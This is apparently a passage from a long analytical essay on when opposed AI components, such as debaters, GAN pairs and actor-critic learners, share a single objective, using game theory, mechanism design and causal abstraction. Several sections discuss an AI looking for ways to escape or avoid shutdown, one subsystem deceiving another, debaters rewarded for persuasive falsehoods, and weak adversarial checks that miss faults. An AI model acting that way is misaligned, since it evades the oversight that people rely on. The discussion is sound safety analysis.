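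If money can change hands, Solomon can use a procedure that doesn't rely on a mistake. Suppose the women are Anna and Beth, and the mother would pay up to 100 to have the child and the impostor up to 50. Both women know this, but Solomon knows only that 70 lies between the two amounts. He asks Anna whether the child is hers. If she says no, Beth gets him for free. If she says yes, Beth can either accept or challenge her answer. If Beth accepts, Anna gets him for free. If Beth challenges, Beth gets him and pays 70, and Anna pays a fine of 5.

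Beth gains from a challenge only if she is the mother. So if Anna is the mother, she says yes and Beth doesn't challenge. If Anna is the impostor, she says no because she expects that saying yes would bring a challenge and a fine. In both cases the mother gets her child and nobody pays. The threat of payment is enough to identify the mother, much as the threat of the sword was, but here the impostor reveals the truth by choosing what is best for her.

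This procedure needs Anna to predict Beth's reply, and economists have looked for designs that depend on weaker assumptions. Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, offer one that works for any number of claimants. It assumes that the players repeatedly rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It also assumes it is common knowledge that the person who values the object most knows that he does. Kagel and Elbittar, in *King Solomon's Dilemma*, used human players to compare this design with an earlier one by the economist John Moore. The two were about equally good at getting the object to the player who valued it most, though Perry and Reny's performed better when the players had incomplete information.

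AI components in training are probably more like the boundedly rational players in Ponti's *Splitting the baby in two* (2000), among whom more successful strategies spread. With such players, every mechanism in the existing literature failed to reach the intended outcome, so Ponti proposed a new one. The procedure with Anna and Beth suggests how this could happen. Once impostors have learned to say no, mothers almost never need to challenge, so a mother who would wrongly give way loses nothing. If enough mothers drift into giving way, false claims become profitable again. A contest may thus weaken the threat on which its equilibrium depends.

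### Whose goal is the intended equilibrium?

When a contest does implement its designer's aim, one could say that the aim is the system's goal by design. A broken corkscrew is still for opening bottles, and a debate system could likewise be for finding truth even when a debate ends in a falsehood, which explains why people call that outcome a failure. But this kind of function comes from the maker's intentions, so a parent who wants fairness and one who only wants quiet would make two systems with different goals, although the children would behave identically in both. The function is also a poor guide to behaviour, since Solomon's threat was for finding the mother and a shrewder impostor would have defeated it.

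After the authority has written the table of outcomes, a change from state 1 to state 2 still moves the outcome from oil to gas, so the outcome keeps tracking the authority's aim without its help. A sceptic could reply that the aim is the designer's alone, because Alice and Bob care only about their own fuel and the table has no entry for compromise. That view fits List's point that designers cause an AI system to exist without being part of it, but it leaves out the system's continued tracking of the aim.

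The best reason to attribute the aim to the players, the rules and whoever enforces them, taken together, is that the outcome changes with the state as the designer's rule requires. An observer can test this by changing the state and checking the outcome. Maskin's energy game produces the required outcome in both states. The version with the blackout does so only if the players happen to settle on truthful answers, and Solomon's procedure fails as soon as the impostor plays better. On this view, a system with the same rules can have a goal with some players and lack it with others.

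This seems the most useful of the three views for AI systems, because it makes a prediction that experiments can contradict. Alice, Bob and the table together still don't satisfy List's definition of an agent, because nothing in them functions as a desire for compromise. Their "goal" is closer to that of a goal-directed system in Nagel's sense than to a person's.

### The adversarial trial

In a common-law trial each advocate tries to win, and people often say that the court seeks the truth. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended this arrangement in 1958 as a remedy for the human tendency to judge too quickly. An official who investigates a case alone soon forms a theory of it, and may then overlook evidence that doesn't fit. Two committed advocates keep the judge from settling on a theory before hearing the best case for each side.

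The philosopher David Luban doubts that a contest between advocates produces truth. Advocates also try to keep damaging evidence out and to make honest witnesses look unreliable, and he sees no reason to think that two such efforts cancel out, since they might add to the confusion instead. Luban would still keep the system because it works about as well as the alternatives and would be painful to replace. He would also let Germany keep its system, in which the presiding judge takes over much of the lawyers' role, including most of the questioning.

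*The Ethics of the Adversary System* argues that a stronger duty of truthfulness on lawyers would make litigation less accurate, because of problems with compliance. This could happen if scrupulous lawyers disclosed what they knew and others quietly did not, since clients with something to hide would then hire the others. Requiring components to share the designer's aim can therefore backfire if only some of them actually do.

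Trials are a problem for the view that an intended equilibrium is only the designer's goal, because they have no single designer. Legislatures and courts shaped them over centuries, for various reasons. Trials are also a problem for the corkscrew view. *The Ethics of the Adversary System* treats truth and justice as two separate possible goals of a trial, and some rules serve one at the expense of the other. For example, a rule that excludes reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally makes sense if trials are for justice, but is hard to explain if they are only for truth.

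Attributing the search for truth to the whole court works better. Besides the two advocates, a court has a judge with a duty to be impartial, penalties for perjury, rules that force each side to disclose documents, and appeal courts that can correct some errors. Without these, the advocates would be doing little more than negotiating, and could settle on any outcome. How far the court pursues truth depends on how closely its verdicts match the facts, and Luban's criticism is a reason to think they match less closely than Fuller hoped. The grounds for attributing the same goal to an AI debate are much weaker if its judge can only score speeches.

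### The case against opposed parts

Some AI safety researchers think designers should avoid this approach in advanced systems. Yudkowsky's *Non-Adversarial Principle* (2017) proposes that human operators and an artificial general intelligence should, by design, never come into conflict. Yudkowsky notes that toaster designers don't use one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it. Under this principle, the makers of an AI with an off-switch should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard the switch.

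If a plan lets an AI search for ways to escape and relies on it finding none, the AI's makers have to anticipate every kind of escape, including kinds no human would think of. It is safer if the AI never runs that search. The principle allows defences against a hostile AI only as a fallback, just as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down but design the plant to prevent a meltdown.

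In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) apply a similar idea to the parts of a single agent. They imagine one subsystem whose goal is accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to measure its success. If the second grows much more capable than the first, its easiest way to succeed may be to fool the first. The general difficulty is getting a subsystem to do a task when it could instead convince the rest of the system that the task is done. They advise aiming for a unified system that doesn't work against itself, and not relying on outsmarting intelligent parts without a strong account of why this will always be possible.

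They also explain why designers end up with conflicting parts anyway. A hard task has to be split into subgoals, and a part that handles a subgoal can't represent the whole goal. A system for building houses may need a part that works on stairs, but that part should aim to produce stairs only as parts of houses. When nobody knows how to split the task further, designers search through many possible solutions, and the search may find a part with aims of its own.

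The best defense of contests is that they can expose faults that no single component would report. The energy authority learned nothing by asking Alice and Bob directly, and a model with a hidden weakness may be unable or unwilling to describe it. An opponent that gains by finding the weakness has a reason to look. Yudkowsky's principle also concerns conflict between an AI and its operators, whereas a designer can set two AI components against each other. A debater looking for errors in its opponent's argument isn't looking for ways to harm anyone, but the same objective can also reward it for looking for falsehoods the judge will believe, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky warns against.

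A single objective doesn't guarantee harmony either. The *Non-Adversarial Principle* concedes that a sufficiently capable AI told only to fetch coffee might look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee after that. The article calls preventing such searches "a major open problem". Until someone solves it, a designer may want an opposing part simply to find out whether the first one has gone wrong.

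But this works only if the opposing part is good enough. Demski and Garrabrant ask for designs that are robust to relative scale, which means that safety shouldn't depend on the parts being similarly powerful. Their example is the training signal that is lost when a generator and discriminator are unevenly matched. A contest used to expose faults doesn't meet this standard, because an attacker much weaker than the defender will find few faults however many there are, and the record will look the same as if the defender were safe.

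## When contrary objectives reduce to a single one

A developer who trains one neural network picks a loss and lowers it by gradient descent. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) increases, and training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Anyone who knows the loss can say what the training is for. When two components are opposed, each follows the gradient of its own loss. If their joint movement still lowered some single function, that function would be a good candidate for the pair's goal in training, because an observer could use it to predict how both components change.

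### The sum of the payoffs

The most obvious candidate for a single objective is the sum of the components' payoffs. In a zero-sum game this sum is constant, so it has no slope and predicts no movement, even while the components are moving fast. An observer who took a high total to be the pair's goal would have to count every outcome as equally good.

In games that are only partly opposed, the sum of the players' payoffs varies, but players who each pursue their own payoff may lower it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the sum is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Each defection raises the defector's own payoff and lowers the sum.

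A different function predicts these players well. It scores mutual cooperation 0, a single defection 2, and mutual defection 3. Whenever one player changes his choice, the score changes by exactly as much as his own payoff. The first defector gains 2 (from 4 to 6) and the second gains 1 (from 0 to 1). Two selfish players who improve their own payoffs step by step therefore behave like one agent raising this score. Neither player cares about the score, and raising it leads them to the lowest total payoff, with each worse off than under mutual cooperation.

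The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced this idea in 1996. The score is called a potential function, and a game that has one is called a potential game. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) describes potential games as those with the same incentives as some game in which all players receive an identical payoff.

Matching pennies has no potential function. If both coins start on heads, Even is winning. Odd then switches to tails, Even switches to tails, Odd switches back to heads, and Even does too. Each switch earns 2 for the player who makes it, so a potential function would rise by 2 each time and end 8 higher, even though both coins show heads again. The energy game with Alice and Bob swapped contains the same kind of loop, so it has no potential function either.

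### Splitting the joint gradient

For learners that adjust continuous parameters, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, gave a way to test for a potential function, and Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, developed it further. Suppose component 1 controls a number *x* and lowers the loss ℓ₁, while component 2 controls *y* and lowers ℓ₂. Stack the two gradients in one list:

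ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂*x*, ∂ℓ₂/∂*y*)

The pair moves in the direction −ξ. Its two entries come from different losses, so in general no single function has ξ as its gradient. To find out whether one does, take the Jacobian, the table of how each entry of ξ changes as each parameter rises:

| | As *x* rises | As *y* rises |
|---|---|---|
| Change in component 1's gradient | *a* | *b* |
| Change in component 2's gradient | *c* | *d* |

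The entry *b* is how much a move by component 2 changes component 1's incentives, and *c* is how much a move by component 1 changes component 2's. If ξ is the gradient of a single function φ, then *b* and *c* are both the mixed second derivative of φ, so they are equal. Conversely, if *b* equals *c* everywhere, then ξ is the gradient of some potential function, and the two components move exactly as a single optimiser descending that function would.

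Any such table splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The symmetric part keeps *a* and *d* and replaces both *b* and *c* with their average. The antisymmetric part replaces *a* and *d* with zero, *b* with half of *b* − *c*, and *c* with the negative of that. Most games have both parts, but if the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call it a Hamiltonian game, after the branch of physics that describes systems with constant energy. The pair then always moves at right angles to the slope of ½‖ξ‖², half the squared length of the joint gradient, so this quantity never changes.

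If two components are strictly opposed, so that ℓ₂ = −ℓ₁, then *c* is always −*b*, and *b* and *c* can be equal only if both are zero. All the interaction in a two-player zero-sum game is therefore antisymmetric, and a potential function exists only if neither component's moves ever affect the other's incentives. Monderer and Shapley's broader definition, which multiplies each player's payoff by its own positive constant, doesn't change this, because no positive constants can make *b* and −*b* equal unless *b* is zero.

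### Two learners that circle

In the standard example, component 1 has the loss *xy* and component 2 has the loss −*xy*. The joint gradient is (*y*, −*x*), so *a* and *d* are zero, *b* is 1 and *c* is −1. The only equilibrium is at *x* = 0, *y* = 0. Matching pennies is essentially this game, if *x* and *y* measure how far each player's chance of showing heads is from one half.

Suppose the pair starts at *x* = 1, *y* = 0. Because *x* is positive, component 2 raises *y*. A positive *y* makes component 1 lower *x* until it passes zero. Component 2 then lowers *y*, and once *y* is also negative, component 1 raises *x* again. With infinitely small steps, the pair moves around a circle, so *x*² + *y*² stays constant.

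Real training takes steps of a definite size. If both components update at once with a step size of 0.1, the new values are *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* + 0.1*x*. Square these and add them, and the cross terms cancel:

(*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, so the squared distance doubles about every 70 steps. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) gives the general factor as 1 + η² for a step size of η. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous updates diverge at every constant step size in games of this type.

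If the components take turns instead, so that component 2 reacts to the *new* value of *x*, the pair stays within bounds. Gidel and colleagues show that it still never reaches the equilibrium, although its average position approaches it. The conserved quantity is now *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy*, so the path is a slightly stretched circle. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) uses a function of this form, the squared distance minus a cross term scaled by the step size, to analyse alternating play. Neither loss specifies whether the components update together or take turns, yet this determines whether the pair spirals outward or orbits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the same game to warn that an equilibrium can exist without training ever converging to it.

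The pair reliably stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium, but that distance isn't its goal by Nagel's standard, which requires a goal-directed system to compensate for disturbances. If someone pushes the pair from a circle of radius 1 to a circle of radius 2, it stays on the larger one. The equilibrium isn't the goal by this standard either, because the pair never gets closer to it.

A designer can add the missing correction. Letcher and colleagues adjust each update with a term built from the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. In the *xy* game this term points at the equilibrium, and with small enough steps the pair spirals in. But component 1 then no longer follows only its own gradient, and they note that compatibility with the original joint gradient does not guarantee that each player acts in its own interest. The pair converges because the designer changed the update rule,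 not because the two losses had a common objective.

### Opposition without interaction

It would be wrong to conclude that strict opposition always excludes a single objective. Letcher and colleagues give a zero-sum game in which component 1 has the loss *x*² + *y*² and component 2 has the loss −(*x*² + *y*²). Component 1 controls only *x*, so its gradient is 2*x*. Component 2 controls only *y*, so its gradient is −2*y*. Together these are the gradient of

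φ = *x*² − *y*²

Component 1 moves *x* towards zero, component 2 moves *y* ever further from zero, and both movements lower φ. The pair behaves exactly like one optimiser, even though any gain for one component is a loss for the other.

This works because each component affects the other's loss but not the other's best action. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that this holds generally for two-player games whose incentives match those of both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. In such games, each player's incentives depend only on that player's own actions. If the number of strategies is finite, each player has a strictly dominant strategy except in special cases such as ties.

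A pay scheme can have the same structure. Suppose two salespeople work in separate towns, and whoever sells less pays the other the difference. The payments cancel out, so the game is zero-sum. Each salesperson does best by selling as much as possible, whatever the other does. Total sales are a potential function, because 10 extra sales raise both the seller's payoff and the total by 10. If the employer wants high total sales, the pair's single objective is the same as the employer's.

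But suppose each can also spoil the other's sales. Spoiling a rival's sale is now rewarded as much as making one, so the potential function becomes the number of sales made plus the number spoiled. The pair still has a single objective, but it is no longer what the employer wanted. Finding a potential function therefore establishes that there is a single objective without showing whether it is the intended one.

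Circling doesn't require strict opposition either. If the losses are *x*(*y* − 1) and −(*x* − 1)*y*, the pair circles around the point (1, 1). The sum of the losses, *y* − *x*, rises and falls as the pair goes around, but an observer still can't tell from it where the pair is heading.

With more than two players, the term "zero-sum" is even less informative. Letcher and colleagues point out that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player whose loss is the negative of the sum of the other players' losses. If the added player has no moves, the others behave exactly as before.

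### The leader's value function

Most contests between neural networks have no potential function, because what one network should do depends on what the other is doing. A contest may still have a single objective in a looser sense if one network learns much faster than the other.

Take the payoff *f* = *xy* − *y*²/2, which component 1 lowers and component 2 raises. The Jacobian has *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1, so both its symmetric and its antisymmetric parts are nonzero and the game is neither a potential game nor a Hamiltonian one. For a given *x*, component 2's best response is *y* = *x*, because the slope of *f* in *y* is *x* − *y*. Suppose component 2 always makes that response before component 1 moves. The payoff is then

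*x*·*x* − *x*²/2 = *x*²/2

Component 1 is now minimising *x*²/2, an ordinary function of one variable. Each step of size 0.1 multiplies *x* by 0.9, so *x* shrinks steadily towards zero, and *y* follows.

Component 1 is the leader here and component 2 the follower. In general, the leader's value function is

*V*(*x*) = max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)

or the worst payoff that the follower can inflict for each choice the leader might make. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) notes that this use of "value function" comes from economics and differs from its use in reinforcement learning. The leader doesn't have to know *V* or predict the follower. In the example, its own gradient is simply *y*. When *y* = *x*, this equals *x*, the slope of *x*²/2. An ordinary gradient step against a follower that has already responded is therefore a step down the value function.

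In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argue that this leader–follower reading fits most machine-learning contests better than a Nash equilibrium does. In their account, the designer of a generative adversarial network looks for a generator that does well against the best discriminator for that generator. The generator's value function then measures how far its images are from the real distribution.

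The paper's example *f* = −*x*² + 5*xy* − *y*² shows how a Nash equilibrium differs from a leader-follower equilibrium. Component 1 chooses *x* to minimize *f*, and component 2 chooses *y* to maximize it. The point *x* = 0, *y* = 0 is not a Nash equilibrium, because component 1 could lower the payoff from 0 to −0.01 by moving to *x* = 0.1 if *y* stayed at 0. But if component 2 moves second, it would respond with *y* = 0.25 and raise the payoff to 0.0525. The payoff after the follower's best response to any *x* is 5.25*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0, so the leader stays there only because the follower would react.

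### What the single objective requires

The follower has to learn fast enough. In the last example, if both components take very small steps, the pair settles at zero when the follower learns faster than the leader, circles when they learn equally fast, and spirals away when the follower is slower. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) prove a general version in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. A sufficiently regular resting point is stable at every ratio of follower to leader learning rates above some finite value if, and only if, it is a strict local leader–follower equilibrium. At equal rates, a pair may settle at points that are not equilibria of any recognised kind.

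Even when a pair is stable, a single objective may describe its path to equilibrium poorly. With *f* = *xy* − *y*²/2 and equal learning rates, the pair spirals in to zero. If it starts at *x* = 1, *y* = −1, component 1, the leader, first raises *x*, which makes the value function worse. The pair stops spiralling only if the follower learns at least four times as fast as the leader.

The follower also has to be accurate. Suppose it always responds one unit too low, with *y* = *x* − 1. It misses its best payoff by only ½, but the leader settles at *x* = 1, where the value function is ½ instead of 0. Jin and colleagues show that if the follower always gets within ε of its best payoff, the leader's training finds a point where a smoothed version of the value function is nearly flat, but their bound includes an error term proportional to ε that further training can't remove.

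Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, prove a less restrictive result, in which the follower takes only one gradient step at a time and may lag behind its best response. The leader must take much smaller steps than the follower, and the follower must choose from a bounded, convex set. The payoff must also be concave in the follower's choice, so any local maximum the follower reaches is also a global one. A deep network used as a follower will usually violate the concavity condition. Even when all the conditions hold, the result guarantees only that the leader finds a nearly flat point of the value function, which may not be its lowest.

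The bound on *y* matters in the *xy* game because without it the follower can make the payoff infinite whenever *x* isn't zero. If *y* has to lie between −1 and 1, the value function is |*x*|, and a leader facing a fast follower heads for zero instead of circling. However, |*x*| has a sharp corner at zero, so a leader with a fixed step size will end up hopping back and forth across it. Jin and colleagues point out that a value function can have such corners even when the payoff is smooth.

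Another complication arises when the leader's choice limits the follower's options. In an example from *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, the payoff is *x*² + *y* + 1, and the follower may choose any *y* between −1 and 1 as long as *x* + *y* is not above zero. A leader that follows the payoff's own gradient ignores the benefit of restricting the follower and goes to *x* = 0, where the follower picks *y* = 0 and the payoff is 1. But the value function is *x*² − *x* + 1, and its minimum is ¾, at *x* = ½. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) describes a similar case in which learners with equal step sizes get stuck away from the leader–follower equilibrium.

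Finally, the follower has to be short-sighted. A follower that planned ahead, like the strategic chooser in the repeated cake-cutting game, could steer the leader, and the value function would no longer predict where the pair ends up. Ordinary gradient training produces followers that take the best immediate step, but a component that models how its opponent learns might not.

### Whose objective it is

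The value function depends on which component leads. Jin and colleagues use the payoff sin(*x* + *y*), which has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If component 1 leads, component 2 can always choose *y* to raise the payoff to its maximum of 1. If component 2 leads, component 1 can always lower it to −1. Each value function is also flat, so, like the summed payoff, it can't predict where the leader will go. The order doesn't affect the final payoff if *f* is convex in *x* and concave in *y*, under the usual conditions of the minimax theorem, but few contests between neural networks have payoffs of that form. A developer may be able to swap the leader and the follower just by changing their learning rates, and so give the pair a different objective without changing either loss.

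When the conditions do hold, the pair passes Dennett's test for a collective agent, because an observer can predict the leader's path from the value function and the follower's response from the leader's position. Oddly, one member of this agent opposes its objective. The follower is trained to raise the payoff, while the pair as a whole lowers the value function. But this opposition serves the objective, since the leader can descend the value function accurately only if the follower keeps finding the worst case. The members' interests coincide in Gardner's clonal groups but not here, so the observer has less reason to expect the prediction to hold in new circumstances.

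The reduction fails, for example, if the developer freezes the follower. With *f* = *xy* − *y*²/2, the leader has the objective *x*²/2 only as long as the follower keeps responding. If *y* is fixed at 1, the payoff becomes *x* − ½. The leader, which had been moving *x* toward zero, now lowers it past zero without limit, even though its loss function and update rule haven't changed.

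## Actor–critic learners: two objectives, one pursuit of reward

An actor–critic learner depends on its critic much as a leader depends on a responsive follower, although its two components need not be opposed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reduces such a learner to a single decision. The actor picks an action *A*, which affects a state *S*, which determines a reward *R*. The critic picks a table *Q* of forecast rewards, one for each action. The actor's objective is the forecast for the action it picks, *Y* = *Q*(*A*). The critic's objective is −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the forecast matches the reward.

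Suppose the actor can pull one of two levers, each of which sometimes opens a box. The left lever opens it with probability 0.2 and the right lever with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 if the box is open (state 1) and 0 if it stays shut (state 0). If the actor pulls the right lever and the critic forecasts *y*, the critic's average squared error is

0.7(1 − *y*)² + 0.3*y*²

The error is smallest at *y* = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. A forecast of 1 would give an error of 0.3. An accurate critic therefore forecasts 0.2 for the left lever and 0.7 for the right, and the actor pulls the right one.

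A high reward does not in itself improve the score on either objective. If the box never opened, a critic that forecast 0 would have a perfect score. The actor would score just as well by pulling a broken lever, as long as the critic still forecast 0.7 for it. Yet together the actor and critic pull the lever that opens the box most often, and it seems natural to say that the learner pursues reward.

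### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese, these figures swap, and a mouse that has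 had time to learn goes left. It also goes left if the experimenter leaves the odds for the cheese alone but makes the floor so icy that the mouse slips three times in four.

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese. To find out which matters only as a means, the experimenter can give the mouse cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

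The result of the test depends on what the experimenter counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone therefore fails the test, but the thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't, because nothing updates the policy after training. A policy with memory could be an exception, if it tried both levers at the start of each episode and then kept to the better one.

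To apply the test to the actor and the critic, an experimenter changes one thing at a time. Suppose the left lever's chance of opening the box rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but the experimenter keeps the critic's table at 0.2 and 0.7. The actor still pulls the right lever. If the experimenter instead leaves the levers alone and changes the table's entry for the left one to 0.8, the actor switches. So the actor responds to the table, not to the levers. The critic responds to the levers, and if the actor sometimes pulled each of them, the critic would change its forecast for the left one from 0.2 to 0.9. By this test, the actor and the critic are two agents with different objectives, and neither objective is the reward.

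### The missing incentive

This leaves the apparent pursuit of reward unexplained. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the same kind of learner to question a popular method of safety analysis. Analysts using this method draw a system as a causal diagram with one agent. They conclude that the agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the agent's payoff. For example, a farmer who waters a field to get a better crop has an incentive to control soil moisture, because moisture lies between the watering and the crop.

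Kenton and colleagues report Christiano's objection, which starts from a seemingly reasonable diagram that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery. The arrows run from the critic's table to the forecast and then to the critic's score. Neither the box nor the reward lies on that path, so under this analysis there is no incentive to influence them. But the learner does systematically influence both.

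Kenton and colleagues attribute the error to the diagram. Their test would have shown that the learner contains two agents, so a rule for single agents doesn't apply. This avoids the false conclusion but doesn't provide the right one, because they had no rule for the incentives of two agents acting jointly. They also drew a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and has a single agent choosing the action to raise the reward. In that diagram the box lies between the action and the reward, and the analysis finds the expected incentive. But Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument that the coarser diagram fairly describes the same system.

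The mistake can matter in practice. Content recommenders may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to train a recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of on real clicks. Developers commonly build this model from past clicks, so if people begin to react differently to what they see, their clicks change, then the user model, and then the recommendations. The user model has the same role as the critic, and the whole system adapts to how it influences people even though the recommending component responds only to the model. The design still looks safe in a causal diagram, because the diagram shows no path from the recommendations through the user's changed opinions to the predicted clicks.

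### When one agent is a faithful summary of two

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. The detailed model contains the levers, the box, the reward, the actor and the critic. The simple model replaces the actor and critic with one agent that chooses a lever to maximise the reward. A translation matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model. It also matches each change an experimenter could make to the detailed model with a change to the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both models give the same probabilities after each pair of matching changes. A valid abstraction is strong if every change to the simple model corresponds to some change to the detailed one. This is a demanding version of the intentional stance,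 since the single-agent description has to predict what happens after these changes as well as what happens without them.

Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the probabilities that the left and right levers open the box, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the average rewards for a shut and an open box. An accurate critic forecasts

*Q*(left) = *r*₀(1 − *s*₀) + *r*₁*s*₀

*Q*(right) = *r*₀(1 − *s*₁) + *r*₁*s*₁

The actor pulls the lever with the higher forecast, or the right-hand one if they tie. These forecasts are the levers' expected rewards, so a single agent that compared the levers by expected reward, with the same rule for ties, would make the same choice for all values of the four numbers. This equivalence is the core of the proof that the simple model is a strong abstraction and that its agent has the reward as its objective.

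With the numbers from the example, the choices are as follows. In the first three rows, the critic adjusts its table to each change. In the last two, a developer has frozen the critic's table at its original values.

| | Forecast for left | Forecast for right | Lever pulled | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original levers | 0.2 | 0.7 | right | 0.7 |
| Left lever now opens the box with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | left | 0.9 |
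| Original levers, but a shut box earns the reward | 0.8 | 0.3 | left | 0.8 |
| Left lever at 0.9, critic frozen | 0.2 | 0.7 | right | 0.7 |
| A shut box earns the reward, critic frozen | 0.2 | 0.7 | right | 0.3 |

An observer who treats the pair as one agent pursuing reward predicts the first three rows correctly and the last two incorrectly. In all five rows, the actor has the same objective and successfully maximises it. The pair's pursuit of reward therefore depends on the critic's estimates staying accurate as the environment changes, and a developer can end that pursuit without changing the actor.

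### Ruling agency out

A definition of agency based on predicting behaviour has to exclude empty cases, because every system maximises an objective that gives all outcomes the same score. One could call the rock in the pipe a perfectly rational agent with no preferences, and no observation would contradict this. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it adopts different policies under at least two settings of the rest of the model.

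They then prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction if none of its parts ever changes its policy in response to a change elsewhere and the simple model keeps all the information on which those parts act. Ten chess programs with fixed weights, voting on each move, are an example. Each may play different moves in different positions, but if someone changed the rules so that losing the king won the game, each program would still play the same move in any given position, and so would the group.

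This result doesn't quite cover the frozen critic, because the actor would still respond if someone edited the critic's table. The definition of non-triviality settles that case, because in a model that contains only the levers, the box, the reward and the choice, the pair pulls the right lever whatever happens to the other three. Jørgensen and colleagues want a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges, partly so that developers could check that debaters aren't colluding.

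Unlike the actor and critic, components with the same objective can fail to form a collective agent, as a second example in the paper shows. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But two separate players can get stuck choosing 0, because either one would get nothing by switching alone. The single-agent model predicts one outcome where the detailed model allows two, so it isn't a valid abstraction.

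If each player instead assumes that the other will respond as well as possible, both choose 1 and the abstraction becomes valid. Whether a group is a collective agent can thus depend on how its members reason as well as on what they want. Kenton and colleagues' procedure goes wrong in such cases because it sorts decisions into agents by the objective they serve. When a person and a robot share an objective, it counts them as one agent, an error that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge and hope to fix.

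### Countries as agents

The abstraction of the actor–critic learner is exact and works by leaving out one component. Jørgensen and colleagues also tested approximate abstractions, which combine many individuals into one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from pollution at home up to a point but suffers from the total pollution of the five countries. Each country sets its pollution level by vote.

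The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with the same kind of preferences as a citizen. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences change the country's. They then tested the method on 500 further examples and compared it with a baseline that assumed pollution would not change. The errors below are summed over the five countries and averaged over the test examples.

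| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the VCG rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit for its citizens. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same mathematical form as the utility the researchers gave a country, so a country under this rule is an exact collective agent by construction. The small remaining error reflects how well the network learned the translation.

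The median vote is a better test because nothing guaranteed that it would fit a single set of preferences. The citizens disagreed about the right level of pollution, yet an observer could predict their collective decisions fairly well from one set of national preferences. But they disagreed only in degree, since their preferences all had the same shape and similar numbers, so the result is weak evidence about components whose objectives are directly contrary.

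Under the third rule, the country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The country acts like a rational agent each time, but not the same one. No model of the citizens' preferences could predict which citizen will be picked, so even the baseline does much worse here than under the other rules. This is an extreme version of the parliament whose successive governments start and cancel the same railway.

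### How well the critic has to keep up

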